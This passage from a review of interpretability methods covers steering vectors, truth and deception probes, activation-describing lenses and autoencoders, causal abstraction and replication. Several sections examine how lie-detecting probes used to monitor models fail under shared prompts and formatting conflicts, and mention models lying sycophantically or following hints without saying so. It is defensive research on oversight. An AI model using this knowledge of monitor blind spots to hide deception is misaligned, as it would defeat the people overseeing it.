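To test whether steering still works when the prompt changes, they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Steering was weaker on average under the new prompts, but it tended to work well on the same datasets as before, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. It carried over less well when the new prompt had changed the model's unsteered behaviour, which matters because people mostly steer to get behaviour that a model wouldn't otherwise show.

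These models are old, and multiple-choice answers may not predict how steering affects longer text. Braun's work helps explain the failures, although it used the same Llama model. Vectors were more reliable when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the vector. Researchers can check both conditions before steering.

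Steering can also affect things it wasn't meant to change. Braun cites earlier findings that high steering strengths make a model's writing worse. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller but more specific example from tests of truth-related directions on factual questions in Llama 3.1 8B. Directions that were each learned from one kind of truth raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average. A direction learned from all kinds together lowered them by about 7%, and one learned from sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user, lowered them further.

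### Do lie detectors detect lies?

Probes for truth and deception have become an important test case because a developer might rely on them to monitor a model. They often reach an AUROC above 0.9 on data like their training examples. (An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe gets every comparison backwards.) It is harder to show that they track truth rather than something that accompanied it in training. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists several such correlates from earlier studies, including negation, how probable the text is, and style. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) adds answer length.

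*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements, and the probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on statements of that kind. On negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they classified true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes from the middle layers did much better. Testing on more statements of the original kind would not have revealed this difference.

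Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such correlates systematically. They had three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first each answer kept its own system prompt, so a probe could score well by detecting the character. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a further test, the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one followed it. For example, the model had to add 7 and 6 and answer in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]". Some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

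| What the probe was trained on | Separate prompts | Shared prompt | Formatting conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| The model's answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

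The first two probes seem to have depended heavily on the prompt. The next two passed the shared-prompt test but ranked answers mostly by whether they followed the instruction. The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include cases where obeying means giving a false answer, so its perfect score on the formatting test is unsurprising, and its shared-prompt result is better evidence. Other correlates probably remain unidentified. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the formatting test and two similar ones but scored only 0.17 with the shared prompt.

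Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts what the default assistant would say, including a flat-earther's lines in a role-play. A probe for intent to deceive could reasonably not flag those lines, and it would then score badly on their test.

A probe's failure to generalise also doesn't prove that the model has no general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred well among five kinds of truth, from definitions to fiction, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and on cases where the user had asked for falsehoods. A single probe trained on all of these did well on all of them, so the activations contain a general direction that probes trained on narrow data miss. Steering along a general direction slightly hurt factual answers, so that direction may be useful for monitoring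 without causing the model to answer truthfully.

They also showed that the angle between two probes does not reliably indicate whether they measure the same thing. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But activations hardly vary along the second axis, so the probes rank them almost identically. Weighting each axis by its variance gives a cosine of 0.998. Across pairs of datasets, a weighted cosine of this kind explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

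Broader training data help with some correlates. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Kumar in which a change of style alone reduced probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance, and training on varied styles restored near-perfect detection. For deception in general, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues found in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that a universal probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results improved it by up to 0.108. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that the larger gain is achievable when the type is known in advance, but someone monitoring a new model may not know what kind of deception to expect.

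## How are readable descriptions of activations checked?

A probe tests for something the researcher chose in advance. Methods that describe activations in words can reveal things the researcher didn't think to look for, but their output is easy to read even when it is wrong. Some methods produce a label, such as "string instruments", that summarises when one neuron or feature is active across many inputs. Others describe a single activation from a single input. Labels are easier to check, because anyone can run the model on more text and see whether the label still fits.

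### Scoring a label

To write labels automatically, researchers usually show a language model the passages on which a feature is most active and ask what they have in common. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, had GPT-4 do this for neurons in GPT-2 XL and tested the labels with simulation scoring. Given only the label and the text of a passage, a simulator model predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. If the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 6 and 2, predictions of 0, 0, 9 and 3 score a perfect 1, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. Predictions of 0, 0, 9 and 9 score 0.82, because they are high on the right tokens but have the wrong relative strengths.

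Detection scoring asks only whether the feature is active. A judge model gets the label and a mix of passages, and picks the ones where it expects the feature to be active. In this invented example, a feature responds to string instruments and is active in 20 of 100 passages:

| Label | Passages picked | Correct picks | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violins | 10 | 10 | 100% | 50% |
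| Music | 40 | 20 | 50% | 100% |

Precision is the share of picked passages that activate the feature, and recall is the share of activating passages that the judge picks. "Violins" is too narrow and "music" is too broad, but their accuracies of 90% and 80% don't show this. Precision also depends on how many of the passages activate the feature. With the label "music", the judge wrongly picks a quarter of the inactive passages. If the feature were active in only one passage in a thousand, the same error rate would give about 250 wrong picks for every right one, a precision of 0.4%.

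*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes an open-source pipeline that labels SAE features and scores the labels in five new ways. One of these, intervention scoring, tests whether a label describes how the model's output changes when a researcher alters the feature. Researchers can also test a label by using it to write new text that should activate the labeled neuron, as Tigges and colleagues had their agents do.

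### Labels that fit only one dataset

A label can pass these tests and still be wrong about other kinds of text. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most activated a given neuron in several datasets. Within one dataset, these sentences often shared a simple pattern, but the top sentences from another dataset shared a different one. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. A label therefore needs to be tested on text from a source that wasn't used to write it.

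In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied two stricter tests to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons. They checked whether each neuron was active on all and only the text its label described, then intervened on the neuron to see whether the labelled concept affected the output through it. Even the highest-confidence labels had high error rates, and the interventions showed little or no causal effect. A label may fit a neuron's strongest activations well but not most of its activity, so a good simulation score on selected passages is weak evidence for an "all and only" claim.

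### Three lenses

The simplest way to decode a single activation is to turn it into a ranked list of tokens. A lens does this by skipping the model's remaining layers. If W is the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits, and "norm" is the final rescaling, a lens computes

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Mh + c))

for an activation h from an earlier layer. The lenses differ in M and c:

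| Lens | M and c | How researchers obtain them |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens (2020) | No change to h (M = I, c = 0) | Nothing to fit |
| Tuned lens (2023) | A learned matrix and offset for each layer | Train them to match the model's final prediction |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | A matrix J for each layer, c = 0 | Average the effect of small changes in h on the final layer |

The logit lens assumes that every layer represents a concept in the same direction. Suppose that in the final layer the first coordinate represents "the" and the second represents "France", but in an earlier layer the first represents "France". The logit lens would then decode an activation of (3, 0) from the earlier layer as "the". If the later layers normally move the first coordinate into the second, J does the same, turning (3, 0) into (0, 3), which is decoded as "France".

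Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defined J for layer ℓ as

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

over a thousand prompts and all pairs of positions with t′ at or after t. The lens therefore includes words that the activation makes more likely later on, as well as the next token. Averaging over prompts removes whatever use the model makes of a concept in one particular context.

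*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) cites evidence from earlier lenses that predictions take shape gradually across layers, and that multilingual models pass through an English-like stage before they answer in another language. The tuned lens predicts the model's output better than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens, but this can be a disadvantage. On a prompt with the answer "red", Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. In the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from its learned offset, which does not depend on the activation.

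### How well does the Jacobian lens hold up?

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six kinds of prompt where the model needs an intermediate concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered the concept best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multi-step questions and large on others, such as poetry and prompts in several languages.

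A lens can show the right word without finding the direction the model uses, so the evaluation also included interventions. On the multi-step questions, ablating the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as ablating the direction from either of the other lenses. Swapping one intermediate concept for another also changed the answer to match the new concept more often with the Jacobian lens's directions than with those from the other lenses.

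One objection is that the direction for "France" might resemble the one for "Paris", so that swapping the country directly changes the answer. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, considers this unlikely because swapping the intermediate (the country) worked much better in the middle layers than swapping the answer (the capital). In the reviewer's replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, though, the two swaps worked about equally well on some prompts.

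The lens is built from effects on a model's output, so some connection between the two is guaranteed. A better test is whether other representations of the same concept also affect the output. Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors into a part that a few lens directions could express, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled the two parts to equal size and used each to try to change which item Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported thinking of. The part expressed by lens directions put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

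The lens can name only single-token concepts, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. A reading of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Readings from roughly the first third of the model are mostly noise, and some later ones make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also found that routine computations can bypass the lens's directions, so they don't consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

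Independent tests of the Jacobian lens have had mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens predicted the next token better than the Jacobian lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues also found the Jacobian lens worst at that task, so the result contradicts theirs less than the title suggests. In the GPT-2 tests, the Jacobian lens also did worse on the following five tokens. That is harder to dismiss, although predicting later words is still different from revealing intermediate steps. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) searched Minerva-7B for words that the model suppressed. Late in the network, the Jacobian lens found 25, including all 21 that the logit lens found, but the four extra cases could easily be chance.

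The review concludes that the lens is good for generating hypotheses but less good for confirming them. In a comment, a reader reported a test that supports this. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting cases where a model followed a hint without saying so, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word counts. The gap was smaller than the margin the reader had set in advance.

### Models that describe activations

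A list of tokens can't express a sentence, so other methods have a language model write the description. In Patchscopes (2024), the researcher copies an activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the model continue. This needs no training if the same model produces the activation and describes it. LatentQA instead trains a model to answer questions about activations, using cases where the source text supplies the answer. Its successors, activation oracles, are also trained to reconstruct the original context.

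Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited Claude with a natural language autoencoder, in which one model describes an activation in text and a second model rebuilds the activation from that description. The first model's reward depends on how well the second rebuilds the activation, so the system needs no labelled answers. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, which brings the share of variance explained to about 0.3–0.4, and further training raises it to 0.6–0.8.

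### Whose knowledge is in the description?

A model that describes another model's activations can also draw on its own knowledge. If it infers from an activation that the prompt mentioned the United States, it can give the currency as "dollar" whether or not the other model has stored that fact. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested for this with three controls in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*

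The first was to give the describing model the prompt instead of the activations. On six sets of factual questions that earlier papers used as benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.64 this way, the same as the LatentQA method. Patchscopes averaged 0.38, even though it got an attempt at every layer and needed only one to be correct. These benchmarks therefore can't show that a method reads anything beyond the prompt.

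Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations and answered the questions from the reconstructed text. With activations from all positions, this roughly matched LatentQA on most of the tasks. Zhao, He and colleagues turned the same two steps into a method in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026). A reader can inspect the reconstructed text before a separate model answers questions about it, which makes invented details easier to spot. But the method is designed to recover the source text, and recovering it doesn't show how the model being studied interpreted it.

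For the third control, Li and colleagues trained the target model on biographies of invented people and asked the describing model about those people. LatentQA got the country of origin right 72% of the time when the facts fitted stereotypes about the names. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%, and with made-up countries it was zero, although the target model had learned the facts.

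They then trained the describing model on a version of the made-up facts. Its average score over six attributes was 0.24 when the target model knew the facts and 0.27 when it didn't, so its answers seem to have come largely from its own training. But a linear probe did no better than LatentQA on average, so the activations may have contained little information about the facts. These tests also used models of about 8 billion parameters and predate natural language autoencoders.

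*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) offers some evidence that the newer descriptions add useful information. Qwen3-8B was asked to judge a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of a few of its own activations than with the text itself. This suggests that the activations hold information the model can't readily report. The result doesn't fully rule out that the describing model recovers the gist of the text and makes the inference itself. The text does contain the information, since Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone.

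### Does a good reconstruction mean a true description?

The built-in reconstruction check tests only whether a description is enough to identify the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a wrong description can identify it just as well. If the model writing the descriptions always wrote "angry" for calm text, and the model reconstructing the activations learned to read "angry" as calm, the reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was false.

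*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how much individual claims matter by changing one at a time and reconstructing the activation again. On a released autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 7B, the descriptions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of their specific claims noticeably affected the score. That 2% is a lower bound, because when a topic was known to be present, a similar check detected it only 28% of the time. Dividing 2% by 28% as a crude correction gives about 7%. The score depends mostly on the overall gist, so a false name or date barely lowers it.

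Dingeto also trained small autoencoders on synthetic data, where the true content was known. In all five standard runs, the two models developed private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. A reconstructor trained separately made little use of that wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their autoencoders, where paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction.

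They found many false claims about the input text. Claims about the text's theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable. These patterns are useful to readers, but they come from claims that someone can check against the text. Claims about the model's reasoning may have a different error rate.

For those claims, the best evidence comes from outside the description. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. Researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Editing a description can also test causation. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, converted both versions into activations, and steered the model with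 the difference between them. This changed the model's rhyme about half the time.

More training doesn't reliably make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on two tests, identifying a book's period and showing the method behind a mathematical answer, rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made descriptions substantially more accurate, but rewarding them throughout training made descriptions vague.

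### Do descriptions help anyone predict the model?

Human studies often measure whether people can predict a model's behaviour better with an explanation than without one. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five older explanation methods this way on text and tabular data, and found clear improvements in very few cases. People's ratings of an explanation also did not predict how much it helped them. Ratings of a description are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps people.

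Researchers also check automated graders against human judgment. Two members of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' team graded 186 descriptions for signs that the model suspected a test, and they agreed with the automated grader 97% of the time. This shows that the grader's judgments closely match people's, but it doesn't show that the descriptions are true.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) ran a prediction test with a language model in place of people. The predictor read a transcript from the model being studied and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. None of three activation-based tools, including natural language autoencoders, led to better predictions than the transcript alone, even after an overnight search for better prompts and settings. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in investigating models fine-tuned to have one narrow quirk.

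The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited concept and the behaviour, but when an edit did change the behaviour, they stated that the concept caused it in only 0.6% of cases. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. If they are right, better descriptions won't provide that information, and researchers will need to run the edited prompt to get it.

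## Can incompatible explanations fit the same model?

Two different accounts of a model's internals can predict the same outputs. Causal abstraction, the most formal way to choose between them, tests whether a proposed algorithm and the network respond the same way when researchers change their intermediate steps. Work since 2023 has shown that several incompatible algorithms can pass this test on the same network.

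### Swapping values between inputs

The task XOR takes two bits and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. One algorithm for it computes P ("at least one bit is 1") and Q ("both bits are 1"), then outputs 1 if P is 1 and Q is 0. Suppose a researcher thinks that a small network works this way and that a certain neuron holds Q. The test has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, (1, 0). P is 1 and Q is 0, so the output is 1.
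2. Run it on a source input, (1, 1), where Q is 1, and save the neuron's activation.
3. Run the base input again with the saved activation in that neuron.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. P stays 1 and Q becomes 1, so the algorithm predicts an output of 0. Check whether the network also gives 0.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. Four base inputs and four sources make 16 swaps for Q. The algorithm predicts a changed output in only five of them. A neuron with no effect would therefore score 11/16, or 69%, so an IIA score means little without a baseline.

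A network may also spread Q over many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) deals with this by rotating the activation, swapping a few of the rotated coordinates, and rotating back. As *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) explains, gradient descent trains the rotation to make IIA as high as possible. If the variable needs only one direction v of length one, the new activation is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

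DAS did best at locating causal variables in the MIB benchmark, but its training rewards any direction that has the desired effect when swapped, whether or not the model normally uses that direction.

### A pathway that the patch switches on

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed the danger with a network of three hidden units. On input x, the units are (x, 0, x), and the output is

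y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

The network copies x to the output through the third unit. The first unit doesn't affect the output, and the second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is zero on every real input. Suppose a researcher patches from a run on 5 into a run on 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The activation changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference in the first unit to switch on the second, and the third unit still holds 1. Because the output matches the run on 5, the patch seems to have found where the network stores x, but it hasn't.

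They then found a similar case in GPT-2 small. On the IOI task, the MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction carrying the S-inhibition heads' signal about name position, both in this MLP and in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the part of each direction that they identified as disconnected from the output and patched again:

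| What they patched | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| The MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The MLP direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The residual stream direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect, which suggests a dormant pathway, while the residual stream direction kept nearly all of its effect. Dormant pathways may be common, because at least three quarters of the dimensions in the MLP's activation have no effect on its output. Many directions can therefore differ between prompts without affecting that output.

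Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the same test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they removed the disconnected part of the third unit's direction, and the patch gave 1.8 instead of 5. But they left the remaining vector shorter than length one. If it is rescaled to length one, as the formula above requires, the patch gives 5 and the third unit passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because the output depends on only one combination of the units. So the test can't separate the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

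Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the directions' roles. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream, so they consider the distinction meaningful in real models.

The two teams got similar numbers for GPT-2 but interpreted them differently. Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of 4% a failure to find anything, because they often get much higher scores with DAS (about 85% in one study of the model Alpaca). They also point out that a patch can remove half the logit difference by lowering the right answer's probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if patching it removes half the logit difference, even if few answers flip.

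Whoever is right about the word "illusion", researchers can compare the effect of patching a direction with the effect of patching the whole component that contains it. In the table, patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, so a direction inside it with a large opposite effect needs further evidence. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues fairly objected that such a direction only has to return the other fact's answer, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on new ones.

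Lin and Liu list the absence of dormant pathways among the assumptions that they want papers to disclose.

### What if the map can be anything?

DAS searches only for linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed any invertible map from a layer's activations to the algorithm's variables. They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

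- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some activation would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each activation identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can decode the input, compute what the algorithm would output after a swap, and return an activation that produces that output. The map itself is then computing the algorithm, so its perfect score gives no information about how the network solves the task.

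The theorem doesn't cover networks with random weights, because they don't meet its last assumption. Sutter and colleagues tested such networks experimentally. They trained flexible maps on language models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using an IOI algorithm with one variable, the order of the names. The maps reached 100% IIA on models with random weights at every size. The largest model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout. Linear maps came close to 100% only on the fully trained model.

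Two other results make this less alarming in practice. IIA was low when the test prompts used names that weren't in the map's training data, so testing on new names exposes at least this kind of overfitting. A perfect map can also be hard to find even when one exists. On a task about whether pairs of vectors are equal, IIA for one algorithm stayed near 50% even with the flexible map, probably because that map was too small.

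Allowing only linear maps avoids the theorem, but it assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, which the test can't verify. Choosing how complex a map to allow involves the same trade-off as choosing the size of a probe, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to make that choice.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

The number of rival explanations can be very large even with strict limits on what counts as one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could search them exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons. They searched it in two ways:

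- Starting from circuits, they ran each subset of the network alone. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its inputs, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two candidates and looked for groups of neurons that matched their variables with an IIA of 100%. They found 159 such matches, with some for each algorithm.

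Some of these explanations differ only in where they place the same algorithm, so there are fewer than 45,543 different algorithms. But the 159 matches alone show that perfect IIA isn't enough to determine which algorithm the network uses.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. No network had exactly one explanation in the circuit search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

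XOR has only four inputs, apart from some added noise, so it offers few ways to tell rival explanations apart. A language model's inputs are far more varied, which might rule out more explanations, but it also has far more components, which might allow more. Méloux and colleagues' closest test of this used a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers, using activations from real images. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

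### Two accounts of the same multiplication

Two teams unintentionally produced conflicting explanations of the same network. The network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must give the reordering that results from applying one after the other. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, the network trains on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs, so it can get the rest right only by learning the rule.

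*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) argued that the network represents each reordering as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one reordering after the other. This account predicts that each answer's score is a sum of characters, where a character is the sum of the diagonal entries of one such matrix. The paper confirmed this from the network's outputs.

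In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues used the same set-up but reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that sort the reorderings into a few classes, called cosets. In their example, each of the two reorderings contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to a neuron's input, and the two contributions add up to zero exactly when the result has object 5 in first place. Signals like this for all 25 combinations of object and position are enough to identify the result.

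*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both teams had missed. The matrices shuffle a small set of vectors among themselves. In the main example, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each reordering therefore gives a neuron that reads one of these vectors one of only five possible values, which explains the classes that Stander and colleagues saw.

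To test their explanation, they turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running it on every pair. If the explanation describes the weights poorly, the guarantee is weak. The program ran three times faster than checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

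This is strong evidence for the explanation in that 45% of networks. For the others, the explanation may be incomplete or the calculation too cautious. The comparison with the earlier explanations is weaker evidence, because Wu and colleagues wrote the proofs for those explanations themselves, and another team might have built stronger ones.

The dispute is also a more hopeful case than the XOR networks. Lan and colleagues describe both earlier accounts as partly correct, and a closer look at the weights was enough to connect them. In the XOR networks, the competing explanations already passed their tests perfectly, so those tests couldn't show which one to revise.

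### Random networks as a control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs a similar test on a BERT model with random weights. The researchers ran the model on 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with a review's sentiment. Several correlations were nominally significant, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

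About one in twenty unrelated directions will pass an uncorrected test at the 5% level, so a standard correction should remove most of these correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because a random network still passes on information about the words. The paper distinguishes four ways an explanation can fail:

- *Estimation error*: the result varies with the data, random seed or settings, or the analysis lacks a correction for multiple tests.
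- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: for example, a researcher shows that a probe can read a concept and claims that the network computes it.

To guard against the last of these, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on null models, which keep the network's architecture but lack the mechanism in question. If a researcher creates B of them, the p-value is

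p = (1 + number of null models that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

With 100 null models, of which three match the real score, p is 4/101, or about 0.04.

In a larger test with 1,000 reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random versions. In the language model Pythia 160M, a probe on the word embeddings explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates of place names. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and by the final layers the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

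The comparison measures what trained layers add to what the words already reveal, so the other layers of BERT may still contain the information. What the layers add is usually the more interesting question. Other null models can be used to test other things, such as randomising a single block of layers to see whether a finding depends on that block. As with the SAEs trained on random networks, a match with the null model mainly discredits the score.

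Null models do little about non-identifiability. Two incompatible circuits could both score far above every random network.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit the data, which doesn't always leave a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example. A network copies its input bit X to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either is 1. Either node alone reproduces the behaviour, so there are two possible circuits with one node each, and neither is simpler.

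A further intervention can distinguish these circuits. If a researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. This leaves the circuit with both nodes, so the simplest explanations were incomplete in this case. In a large model, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish competing explanations. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring sparser circuits didn't single out one explanation in their networks.

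Another reply is that explanations only need to help people predict and control a model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make the same predictions from different starting points. The dead-salmon paper also leans toward this view, but adds that a useful-looking score still needs a null model and an estimate of its uncertainty. Someone who thinks that a network implements one true algorithm also needs evidence that rules out the others.

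The pragmatic reply works only if the rival explanations predict the same result for whatever someone plans to do. In the two-node network, if an engineer trusted the circuit containing only A and removed that node to stop the behaviour, the behaviour would continue. A report that either node is sufficient would have prevented this mistake, even though it doesn't choose one circuit over the other.

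## Do published findings reproduce and generalise?

An explanation can pass every test in a paper and still depend on a bug in the code or on one set of prompts. "Does it replicate?" can mean several things. About a paper that reports a circuit in GPT-2 small, one could ask:

- Does the published code run?
- Does running it again give the numbers in the paper?
- Do researchers who write their own code find the same circuit?
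- Does the circuit explain the behaviour on other prompts, and in other models and sizes?

Buggy code can give the same wrong number every time, and a real circuit may exist in only one model, so whether a finding reproduces, whether it is correct and whether it generalises each need separate evidence.

### Rerunning 30 projects

In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a group of AI agents that read a project's report, run its code and try to repeat its results. They tested it on 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent had tried to replicate a known study, such as the one on the IOI circuit. In another ten, an AI agent had investigated an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories that human researchers had published with their papers.

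MechEvalAgent marks each item on a checklist as pass or fail:

| Dimension | Examples of what a project needs |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Conclusions that match the recorded results, reasons for key choices, error bars or statistical tests |
| Reproducibility | Code that runs and computes what it should, a software environment that others can restore, results within 5% on a new run |
| Generalisability | At least one success on a new model and one on new data, and at least one on a similar task if the project proposes a method |

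The agent that repeated the experiments could see the plan and the code but not the report, so it couldn't copy the conclusions. A separate agent then compared the results. Each evaluation ran three times, and a project failed an item if it failed in any run.

Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility item, and 80% failed at least one coherence item. The first figure sounds worse than it is, partly because the reproducibility list has eleven items. A project with an independent 80% chance of passing each item would fail at least one 91% of the time. Some items also only concern duplicated or unnecessary code, and AI agents often fixed their errors a few steps later.

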